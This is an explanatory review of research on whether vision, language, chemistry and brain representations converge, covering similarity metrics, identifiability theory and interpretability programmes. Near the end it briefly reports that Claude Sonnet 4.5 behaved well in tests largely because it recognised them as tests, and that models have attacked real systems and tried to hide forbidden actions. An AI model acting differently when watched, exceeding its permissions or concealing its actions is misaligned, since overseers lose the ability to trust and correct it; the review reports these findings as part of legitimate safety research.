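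How closely a language model aligns with vision models also depends on its training task. The 109-million-parameter encoder in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* learned to give similar vectors to different texts about the same image. Its training didn't include the images, yet its neighbour score with DINOv2 on those images was 0.184, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, so closer alignment doesn't require greater general ability. In a comparison on the same texts, this kind of training reached the same alignment with about 22 million examples as next-word prediction did with 900 million.

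Koepke and colleagues found that alignment between video and language models rose only slightly as the language models improved. Gröger and colleagues found a clear rise in the calibrated neighbour score, but only with their two largest video encoders, and they found no rise in calibrated CKA. For sound, Koepke and colleagues found no rise in alignment, possibly because the recordings' captions were so brief.

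### Correcting for noisy captions

Most of these tests pair each image with one caption, although an image can have many accurate captions and a caption can fit many images. Koepke and colleagues removed this one-to-one pairing. When they added up to 12 generated images per caption, the neighbour score fell from 0.119 to 0.012. When they instead added up to 11 generated captions per image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

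The neighbour score fell because an image's nearest neighbour was now often another image generated from the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour was still a caption for something else. The models themselves had not become less alike, and CKA and RSA hardly changed on the same data. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this drop, unlike the one in the larger collections, as a limitation of the neighbour score.

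*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, also from November 2026, uses extra captions as repeated measurements of the same scene. If the part of a vector that is specific to one caption is unrelated to the image, it lowers CKA in a predictable way:

raw CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Text reliability measures how much a model's vector for a caption depends on the scene rather than on the particular caption. It would be 1 if the model gave every caption of a scene the same vector. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the model's vectors for one set of captions with its vectors for a second set describing the same scenes, because only the part that depends on the scene should recur in both.

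The study applied this to 16 language models and the largest DINOv2, using 3,200 photographs from the COCO collection with five captions each. Every model saw the same image file, so image reliability was 1. Five of the results were:

| Language model | Raw CKA | Text reliability | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22M parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 |
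| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 |

MiniLM-L6 has by far the highest raw score, although it is tiny. It is a sentence encoder, trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so the wording of a caption affects its vectors less. After the correction, both Pythia models score slightly higher than MiniLM, and Qwen2.5-7B, whose raw score was little more than half of MiniLM's, scores nearly the same.

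Correcting for reliability can also change the trend with model size. Within the Pythia family, raw CKA fell as the models grew, almost entirely because text reliability fell. Corrected CKA rose slightly on the photographs and stayed roughly flat on a second dataset of 5,000 video clips. In the BLOOM family, raw CKA rose with size on the photographs, but about two thirds of the increase came from better reliability. Changes in reliability might also explain some of the levelling off in newer models, though the study didn't include the newest ones.

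Each video clip had 20 captions, enough to check the method. The method used two captions per clip to predict CKA after averaging 6, 12 or 18 others, with an average error of at most 0.004. A similar test on the photographs was not precise enough to pass the standard set in advance. The corrected score measures agreement with what people typically write about a scene, so averaging more captions can't recover details that nobody mentions, such as the pattern on the wallpaper.

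### What a high score would look like

A cross-modal score is hard to judge without knowing what score would be high. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares several kinds of model pair on about a thousand items. Two models of the same modality typically shared about half of each item's ten nearest neighbours, a score of about 0.5. The best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3 on the COCO and DOCCI captions. Among models trained to match images with text, CLIP scored 0.32 on COCO and 0.29 on DOCCI, and the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scored 0.41 and 0.45.

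Even CLIP, which was trained directly on matched pairs of pictures and text, scores far below 1. This makes the separately trained models look better by comparison. But CLIP connects pictures and words well, so the neighbour score is a poor measure of that ability.

In the same study, agreement on the Wikipedia images was strongest between fairly late layers, peaking at 0.143 between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the highest score. Reducing the language models' vectors from 1,536–5,120 dimensions to about 100 preserved most of the agreement, but reducing them much further destroyed it. The agreement therefore involves a small part of each language model's space, though more than a few directions.

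Koepke and colleagues tested the limits of the agreement between vision and language models on ImageNet photographs, using captions of various lengths written by Gemini. The similarity score between DINOv2 and the language models was 83–92% of the score between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. Scores rose with caption length up to about 100–250 words, but further lengthening did not raise them.

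The two shares differ because the smaller directions of variation have little weight in CKA. When the researchers kept only the three largest directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, which carried 80% of CKA's weight, the RSA score was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 when they restored the smaller directions. Restoring them lowered the score between two vision models, or between two language models, by at most 0.02. The smaller directions therefore contain structure that models share within a modality but not across modalities.

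Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models organise the same categories differently in detail. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it. But when they computed RSA separately within each ImageNet category, the cross-modal score was 77–85% of the vision models' score, a higher percentage than for the whole collection. Percentages of different baselines aren't strictly comparable, but this is some evidence against the view that the models mainly disagree about items within a category.

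The choice of baseline matters too. Two language models that read the same caption can represent it similarly because of its wording as well as the scene it describes. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* reports that the median raw CKA between pairs of language models was 0.57 when both read the same captions and 0.19 when they read different captions of the same photographs. Koepke and colleagues gave both models in each same-modality pair the same captions or images, so some of the stability of their baselines may come from details that a caption and its photograph cannot share.

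Vision models are also less alike than the word "ceiling" implies. On the COCO photographs, after the correction for noisy captions, Pythia-6.9B scored 0.672 for similarity to the largest DINOv2, and the closest vision model from another family scored 0.679. Another type of vision model, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored only about 0.12. On the video clips, Pythia-6.9B scored 0.546 and the closest vision model scored 0.684. Whether a language model matches DINOv2 as closely as another vision model does therefore depends on the data and on which vision model is used for comparison.

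### Facts and definitions

Gröger and colleagues found agreement among the nearest 1% of items. Koepke and colleagues found that such agreement persists even in a collection of 15 million. They also found that it nearly vanishes for the ten nearest items in that collection, which Gröger and colleagues didn't test, so both sets of measurements can be right. The dispute is over whether agreement about the nearest 1% counts as convergence. Koepke and colleagues say that full convergence would also require fine-grained agreement, while the Aristotelian hypothesis requires only shared neighbours and doesn't specify how near they must be.

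"Converging" can also mean either becoming more alike or ending up the same. A score of 0.008 counts strongly against the claim that today's vision and language models have the same representation, but it doesn't refute Huh and colleagues' proposal that they are slowly becoming more alike. The levelling off in newer models challenges that proposal more directly, and whether better captions would restore the trend is a factual question.

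A second factual question is how much of the remaining gap comes from the captions and how much from the models. Koepke and colleagues attribute it mainly to the models, because longer captions eventually stop helping. Correcting for noisy captions nearly closes the gap for Pythia-6.9B on photographs, but this correction has been worked out only for CKA, which also gave the smallest gap in Koepke and colleagues' tests. An equivalent correction for RSA would be more informative than the one for CKA.

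*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* tests another kind of convergence, whether a word's direction in the Jacobian lens has the same effect in another model. A rotation fitted on other words mapped the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions from the text-only Llama-3.1-8B into Qwen3-VL-2B, which reads images and text. Adding the mapped difference to Qwen's vectors for a photograph of a dog changed its answer from "dog" to "elephant".

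Qwen3-VL had learned from images and text together, but the method also worked on image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score that the models use the structure they share. However, the classifiers had learned from labels that people chose, and recognising an elephant requires only a broad category, the kind on which the other studies already found agreement. Between language models, this kind of similarity rose with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

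## Why separately trained networks might converge, and why they might not

Vision and language models agree about broad categories far more than expected by chance, even though they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues attribute this to three pressures on training: networks have to do many tasks, large networks can reach better solutions, and training favours simple solutions.

### What the three pressures assume

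Fewer representations can support ten tasks than can support one of them, so networks that do more tasks should have fewer ways to differ. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks in one. The premise that more tasks leave fewer solutions is hard to dispute for a network's outputs, because a new task can only rule solutions out. But many different internal representations can produce the same outputs.

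Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that a linear network with one hidden layer can produce the same outputs from many different hidden vectors. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden vector W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change the hidden vectors but leaves every output the same.

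Two networks can give the same outputs but represent their inputs differently. Suppose a two-layer network only has to reproduce its inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If neither layer changes them, the hidden vectors are at right angles, and the cosine between them is 0. If the first layer instead turns (0, 1) into (1, 1) and the second turns it back, the outputs are the same but the cosine is 0.71. In a larger example, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Neither good generalisation nor robustness to noisy inputs rules out such arrangements.

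The argument from size is that if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones. This holds only if different training objectives have similar optima. The small text encoder that aligned with DINOv2 better than Qwen2.5-72B did was trained to match different texts about the same image. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports that its neighbour score was 0.184 with this objective. When the same encoder was trained on the same texts, the score was 0.111 with next-word prediction and 0.088 with matching two masked copies of one text. Longer training might narrow these gaps, but at this scale the objective made a large difference. A larger network can also represent more of the alternatives, so size alone is no reason to expect agreement.

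Huh and colleagues' argument therefore also requires a preference for simple solutions. This preference can come from explicit penalties such as weight decay or from the training process itself, and they suggest that it is stronger in larger networks. In the two-input example, the squared weights add up to 4 in the version with right angles and to 6 in the other, so a penalty on large weights would favour the version with right angles. Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this for their linear networks. If the total squared weight is as small as possible, the training data determine the dot product between every pair of hidden vectors, so the hidden vectors can differ between networks only by a rotation or reflection. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights are similarly constrained. Simulations of non-linear networks followed the same principles.

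However, the result depends on what "simple" means. When Braun and colleagues minimised the size of the hidden vectors and output weights, the hidden layer reflected only the hierarchy of categories the network had to learn. When they minimised all the weights, it also reflected similarities between the inputs. Similarities between pixel inputs are very different from those between word inputs, so keeping all the weights small could give vision and language networks different hidden representations even if both had learned the same categories.

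### From co-occurrence to a shared arrangement

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would occur in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each modality observes them one-to-one, so every event has exactly one image and one text of its own. The network is a contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. The proof goes as follows:

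1. With probability q, the network receives two observations, a and b, from nearby moments. Otherwise it receives two that someone has drawn independently.
2. The network gives each observation a vector f, and uses the dot product f(a) · f(b) as its estimate of the log odds that the two came from nearby moments.
3. By Bayes' rule, the best possible estimate is

   log( q p(a, b) / ((1 − q) p(a) p(b)) ) = PMI(a, b) + log( q / (1 − q) )

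4. The last term is the same for every pair, so a perfectly trained network has dot products equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. Vectors with these dot products exist if the co-occurrence probabilities are smooth enough.
5. Because observation is one-to-one, replacing events with images or texts only renames them. The probabilities don't change, so the PMI between two images equals the PMI between the matching texts.

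A vision network and a language network would then have the same distances between items, and a rotation or reflection plus a shift would turn one space into the other.

For example, suppose a camera sees only dogs, cats and cars, and pairs of nearby observations are distributed like this:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12% | 4% | 9% |
| Cat | 4% | 18% | 3% |
| Car | 9% | 3% | 38% |

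Dogs and cats each make up 25% of observations, and cars make up 50%. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of dog and car is log(0.09 / (0.25 × 0.50)) = −0.33. For dog and cat it is log(0.04 / (0.25 × 0.25)) = −0.45, and for cat and car it is −1.43. By this measure, a dog is slightly more similar to a car than to a cat, perhaps because the dogs are out in the street. If the text has a separate word for each of the three, a language network will learn the same PMI values.

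Now suppose the captions call both animals "pet". Adding the animals' rows and columns together gives 38% for two pets, 12% for each order of pet and car, and 38% for two cars. The PMI of pet with pet is log(0.38 / 0.25) = 0.42, and the PMI of pet with car is log(0.12 / 0.25) = −0.73. The language network gives the dog and the cat the same vector, well away from the car. The vision network still places the dog closer to the car, so no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other.

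Both networks have learned their own data perfectly, so a larger model or more data of the same kind would not help. The proof fails at its last step because two different events have the same caption. The proof also doesn't cover random variation, such as when one scene can have many captions.

Another gap is that most of the language models in the original comparisons were not contrastive learners of this kind. Next-word training controls the dot product between the vector for a context and the vector for a possible next word. It doesn't directly determine the dot product between the vectors for two contexts, which a similarity score uses.

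### When training determines a representation

A different line of theory covers next-word prediction. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text, f(x) is the model's last vector and g(y) is its output vector for the token y. Suppose that two models, 1 and 2, give exactly the same probabilities. If one divides the probability of a token u by that of another token v, the sum cancels. Taking logarithms gives

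(g₁(u) − g₁(v)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(u) − g₂(v)) · f₂(x)

If the vectors have M dimensions, M different pairs of tokens give M such equations. As long as the differences between output vectors point in M independent directions in each model, one can solve the equations and get

f₁(x) = T f₂(x)

with the same invertible matrix T for every text x. This requires at least M + 1 possible answers. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions has enough, but a classifier with 1,000 classes and a 2,048-dimensional last layer does not.

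The theorem gives only limited support for convergence. It applies only to the last vector, and the linear map T can stretch the space as well as rotate it. For instance, a linear map connects a network that multiplies colour by 3 with one that multiplies shape by 3, although the two networks place different pairs of objects closest together. The theorem also assumes that both models make the same predictions from the same inputs, so it can help explain why two language models represent things alike, but not why a language model and a vision model would.

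It also doesn't automatically extend to models whose predictions are only nearly identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can both be arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have dissimilar representations. This could happen with rare tokens. Lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the average loss if the token almost never occurs, but it changes the logarithm in the equation above by 6.9. The paper suggests that something about larger models, beyond their accuracy, may make their representations more alike.

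*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* covers different modalities. It studies joint-embedding networks, which learn to give similar vectors to two inputs that are paired in the training data, while another part of the loss stops all the vectors from becoming the same. If the image pairs and the text pairs connect the same underlying scenes equally often, both networks have the same training problem, even though their inputs differ. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations and reflections, the networks must learn the same arrangement of vectors. The paper proves that there is only one such solution when the loss forces the vectors' dimensions to be uncorrelated and equally variable, provided that the patterns the network keeps are clearly stronger than those it drops. This is a stronger result than Roeder and colleagues' because rotations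 and reflections preserve the angles between vectors.

When the pairs differ, there is still a limit on how far apart the two arrangements can be:

misalignment ≤ (2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

Each table K records how often one modality's training pairs connect any two scenes, adjusted for how common the scenes are. The double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences, and δ is the gap in strength between the weakest pattern kept and the strongest one dropped. The error never exceeded 18% of the limit in 300 simulated worlds, so the limit is loose.

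The theory also explains how a network can handle many captions for one scene. When a network learns to match two people's captions of a photograph, it has to rely on the scene, because the wording differs. A network that learns to match two masked copies of one caption can also use the wording, and whatever it stores about wording cannot match anything in a picture. On photographs with five captions each, the scene accounted for about 80% of the main part of the representation in the network that matched different captions, compared with 66% in the network that matched masked copies and 61% in the network trained on next-word prediction. But the proof still assumes that every observation identifies its scene, so it doesn't cover a caption that consists only of the word "pet".

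### A shared world or shared training

Networks might also agree because people train them on similar material in similar ways. People choose what to photograph, and other people decide which parts to mention in a caption, so images and captions both reflect human interests. Many of the networks also share the transformer architecture. Even the text encoder that aligned so well with DINOv2 had an indirect link to images, because most of its training texts came from a captioning model that uses CLIP to process images.

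Training choices affect alignment. In one experiment from the same paper, one image network learned to match two frames of a video clip, and another learned to match two crops of a single frame. DINOv2, which also learned from crops, had a higher neighbour score with the crops network (0.144) than with the frames network (0.132). A text network that had learned to match different captions of a clip scored higher with the frames network (0.067) than with the crops network (0.059). All these networks learned about the same world, but they were more closely aligned when their training pairs had more in common.

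Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that controls everything the networks might share, and nobody seems to have run one in full. Researchers could build a simulated world and record it with two sensors, such as a camera and a log of forces and contacts, so that no human captions are involved. They would train some networks with different architectures and objectives on separate recordings of one world, and others with the same architecture and objective on worlds that contain the same objects but obey different physical laws. Then they would show all the networks the same scenes, including kinds absent from their training. If a shared world causes convergence, networks trained on the same world should represent the scenes similarly despite their different designs, and more so as they get better at predicting that world. If shared training causes it, networks with the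 same design should represent the scenes similarly even though their worlds differ.

The closest evidence comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters and others as the positions of its atoms in space. On small molecules, these two types aligned more closely than the vision and language models tested by Huh and colleagues. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this partly to the string containing most of the relevant information in a small molecule's three-dimensional structure. This fits the theory, since the string and the structure are much closer to a one-to-one match than a photograph and its caption. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately also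 had representations more similar to those of the best model.

On familiar materials, however, models with different architectures but the same training data were more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. On large molecules unlike anything most of the models had seen, nearly all of them predicted poorly, and their representations instead grouped by architecture and contained little information. Yet by a measure of overall arrangement, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials. High agreement can therefore mean that networks are all missing the same details.

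Edamadaka and colleagues see the trend with accuracy as a sign of convergence on physical reality, but accept that data and architecture still limit current models. The grouping by training data fits the shared-training explanation better. Most of the models that work with atomic positions also learned energies calculated with a standard approximate method, so their representations could be converging partly on that approximation.

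### Success without agreement

In the chemistry study, MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but aligned only weakly with the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it found a solution that works for a narrow range of molecules, since one of the other good models did much better on a more varied test. That would be consistent with the argument from tasks.

After stitching a network trained on coloured squares to one that reads digits, Smith and colleagues found similar results with more realistic networks. They joined a network trained on photographs to the last layer of one that recognises ten bird species from their songs, and trained the map between them to assign each of ten kinds of photograph to a species. The combined network was right 88.4% of the time, while the birdsong network scored 78.0% on its own task. The clusters of random numbers that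 had worked with the digit reader also worked in the later layers of a network that classifies photographs. With the digit reader, accuracy fell as the clusters spread out and became harder to separate. The researchers reject a common understanding of reality as the explanation for these results, because random numbers contain none. They tested only stitching, so neighbour scores and other comparisons of distances could still be evidence of convergence.

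*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the researchers could draw every internal neuron's activity as an image. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed goal. The researchers converted it into a layered network, then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by ordinary gradient descent.

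The bred network represented the left–right symmetry early and used it throughout, and it had separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one of its weights could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons showed irregular patches, the symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing any weight distorted the picture. Examining other directions in its activations revealed no hidden order.

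This result counts against the idea that training reliably finds the simple solution. The architecture was taken from the bred network, so it can implement the orderly version, but gradient descent found a different one. The study is a much weaker test of convergence in large models. Each network does a single task, while Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that do many, and the three bred pictures are rare successes out of a huge number of possible ones.

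Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are disorganised in the same way. Their examples include GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. But a wrong answer doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it. There is also some evidence of the opposite in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used its "6 plus 9" feature both for plain sums and for dating a journal volume. For the skull, the researchers could compare the trained network with an orderly one, but nobody has an equivalent for a language model.

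## What these findings do and do not show about intelligence

Researchers have explained parts of how several networks work, and networks trained on different kinds of data represent things more similarly than chance would predict. Some researchers hope such findings will lead to general principles. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) investigate why AI models resemble brains, partly because the answer might reveal laws of information processing that all neural networks share.

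An argument from today's networks to intelligence in general needs four premises:

1. The mechanisms that researchers have found are typical of how a network works.
2. Separately built networks share these mechanisms.
3. What they share reflects the world, and not just the human-made data and methods they have in common.
4. What they share is what makes a system intelligent, meaning able to do well on a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

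If all four were true, we could study a few networks and learn what any intelligent system has to contain. The argument fails if any one of them is false, even if the evidence for the other three is strong.

### From explained cases to whole networks

The best case for the first premise comes from people who think full explanations are within reach. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters. If neurons are already understandable, researchers can study them directly and use AI agents to run many experiments on them, rather than generalise from a few chosen examples. Shone and Dunlap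 found that steering a model through its neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and that neurons helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

Researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most of their published cases were short prompts with a clear answer, whereas people now use models for long tasks with many steps. Even a good explanation may describe only one of several circuits that pass the same tests. The neuron studies also used models whose weights are public, and testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models with secret architectures.

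### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, write that progress towards that goal had disappointed them, including their own. They give several technical reasons:

- Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away.
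- Components take over from damaged ones, so interventions don't give clean results.
- Superposition, especially across several layers, makes features hard to isolate.
- Models now sample long texts, hold conversations and use tools, which makes their computations much more complicated.

Nanda's team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges methods by their results on measurable tasks. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of the company's tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that such a simple method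 worked without anything close to a full understanding of the model.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think ambitious work should stop, and they accept that it might succeed with more time. In the comments on their Alignment Forum post, one critic objects that planning for results within ten years steers people away from basic discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

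Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to this difficulty. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read a model's text may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

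These decisions are weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible. A team could expect a full explanation in ten years and still drop the goal because it needs results within one year. But the decisions count against the first premise as a claim about present knowledge, since two of the teams with the best access to leading models don't think they have explained how those models work in general. Cammarata's work, which came out ten months after DeepMind's announcement, challenges one item on DeepMind's list, superposition. It does much less to address backup components and long tasks, which would be problems even if every neuron had a single clear function.

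### Comparing networks with brains

Most evidence for the second premise comes from networks that share training data, an architecture or both. Comparing networks with brains is a better test because brains have a different structure and were not trained on web pages.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes how, for images, sounds and text, networks that do better on AI tasks also tend to predict brain activity better, once researchers have fitted a linear map between the network's activity and the brain's. The order of processing also matches, with early layers best at predicting early areas of the visual system and later layers best at predicting later ones. The proposed explanation is that minimal solutions to hard tasks align strongly. Huh and colleagues make a similar argument, based on many tasks and a preference for simplicity.

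Earlier studies mostly compared finished models that differed in several ways at once. Raugel and colleagues instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, Meta's image model, to vary model size, amount of training and kind of image separately. They used two sets of brain recordings. In one, eight people each looked at 10,000 everyday scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which shows where the brain is active. In the other, four people looked at 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows more precisely when it is active.

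If X holds the model's activations for each image and Y the brain's responses, ridge regression finds the table of weights W that minimises

|Y − XW|² + λ|W|²

The second term keeps the weights small, and λ sets how strongly it does so. The researchers then predicted responses to images they had not used to fit W. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

For the largest model, the score averaged 0.09 across all voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue that fMRI measures. It reached 0.45 in the best voxel, where the model predicted about 20% of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. Regions further from V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, tended to be best predicted by later layers, with a correlation of 0.38. The match in time was closer, with later layers best predicting later brain activity. The paper gives that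 correlation as 0.96 in one place and 0.84 in another.

The model also came to match areas near V1 early in training, and areas in the front of the brain only after much more data. Across 15 regions, the amount of training needed to reach half the final score correlated with the region's distance from V1 (0.91) and with how much the region grows between infancy and adulthood (0.88). Raugel and colleagues suggest that the model's training may mirror some of the brain's development. However, the two correlations are probably not independent evidence, because regions farther from V1 also tend to grow more. All the recordings also came from adults, so they did not measure development directly.

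### How much the regression contributes

The usual criticism of these scores is that the linear map is too flexible. The regression can pick out whichever directions in the model happen to predict a voxel, enlarge them and ignore everything else. A linear map can therefore connect two systems that differ in which items they represent as most alike. Testing the map on new images guards against memorisation of the old ones, but not against this selective weighting. In Raugel and colleagues' study, even an untrained network scored 0.03, a third of the average score after training.

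*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) shows how much the choice of map matters. The researchers used four networks to predict people's brain responses to 515 images, then checked how often the real response closest to the prediction was for the right image. Guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time.

| Comparison | Right image ranked first |
|---|---|
| Network to brain, map close to a rotation | 29% at best |
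| Network to brain, ridge regression | 51% at best |
| Brain to brain, in a shared space | 82% |

The extra freedom of regression nearly doubles the success rate, from 29% to 51%, so critics are right that it makes the match look better. But regression doesn't create the match, because 29% is still far above chance. The 82% for comparisons between brains came from a different procedure, so the gap between 51% and 82% is only a rough guide to how far the networks fall short.

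Whether to use a linear map depends on the research question. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) argues that researchers should measure a map's complexity instead of accepting only linear maps. A complex map may be fine for finding out whether a brain area contains some information, but it is little help in finding out how the area arranges that information.

High scores also don't show which model works most like the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with the human visual cortex, using both RSA and a linear map. Meta's V-JEPA 2 models scored highest, but several models were effectively tied. The paper proposes a stricter test, which starts by scoring how closely a model's layer matches each of several brain regions. It then compares this set of scores with the set that a region of another person's brain gets. Models do worse on this test than brains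 do.

A related test uses a network in place of the brain, so that the right answer is known. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) treated one network as the unknown system and compared candidate models with it by linear regression and CKA. The comparisons usually used only 3,000 of that network's units, since brain recordings are also incomplete. The scores varied in how well they identified the right architecture, depending partly on the images used.

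Scores can also be too low. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that two networks may mix the same features differently across their neurons and so look less alike than they are. Separating the features in two vision networks with sparse autoencoders before fitting the linear map improved the prediction of brain responses by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for the other. Part of the gain might come from giving the regression more input variables.

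Two models can both resemble the brain without being much like each other, because what a model shares with the brain depends on the kind of model it is. In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), vision models mainly matched visual regions, especially in the models' deeper layers, while language models matched a wider range of brain networks.

There is also a gap between the first two premises. The first is about mechanisms, such as a step from Dallas through Texas to Austin, while the brain comparisons cover only representations, so they can't show that a brain and a network run the same algorithm.

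### The world as people photograph it

Raugel and colleagues' experiment also bears on the third premise. They trained three models of the same size on 10 million images each. One learned from ordinary photographs, mostly from the web, another from satellite images, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training. Nobody chose the satellite or cell images to resemble what people see in daily life, so this is fairly good evidence that some visual structure, perhaps edges and textures, is common to many parts of the physical world.

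The model trained on ordinary photographs nevertheless matched the brain best on all three measures and in most of the regions tested, including V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest that this is because human brains have learned from similar scenes. The test also favoured that model, because the people in the scanner looked at everyday pictures, which were unfamiliar to the other two models. Repeating the comparison with satellite images would help to separate the two explanations.

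If Raugel and colleagues are right, the third premise is harder to state, because reflecting the world and reflecting human data are not fully separate. Ordinary photographs show the part of the real world that people live in and find worth recording. A network that converges with the brain because both learned from that part has learned something true, but it may still have little in common with an intelligent system that lives elsewhere or has different senses. The chemistry models raise the same difficulty, since many of them learned from approximate energies.

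Agreement with the brain also grows slowly as models get larger. The average score rose from 0.096 to 0.107 between DINOv3 models with 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters, a roughly fiftyfold difference in size. The gain was reliable and concentrated in higher brain regions, but it doesn't suggest that somewhat larger models of this kind would match the brain closely.

### Good predictions without the expected model

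The link between ability and alignment gives the fourth premise some support. If better networks are more alike, perhaps they are better because of what they share. But larger models improve in many ways at once, so something else could be responsible. A network can also match a brain area's responses to pictures without having that area's abilities. DINOv3's later layers can be used to predict some activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area associated with planning, but this doesn't mean that DINOv3 can plan.

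There are also networks that do well without the general model one might expect to find. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

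F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of force values and had it predict the rest. They then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Vafa and colleagues draw a comparison with Kepler, who could describe orbits accurately before anyone knew the law of gravity. Their result shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee a general model that transfers to new questions. It is weaker evidence about what the network contained. Predicting the next position doesn't require a separate representation of force, and the network might have held the relevant information in a form that brief further training couldn't use.

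In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how Llama-3-8B and other models do arithmetic. They found many neurons that each detected a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and made answers that fitted it more likely. The models produced the right answer because it fitted the most patterns. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguished it from both memorising answers and using a proper algorithm.

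One reply to both studies is that the models were small or are now old. The transformer trained on orbits was trained on nothing else, and a system trained on many tasks might be more likely to learn the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues did get similarly poor force laws from several large language models, but those models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

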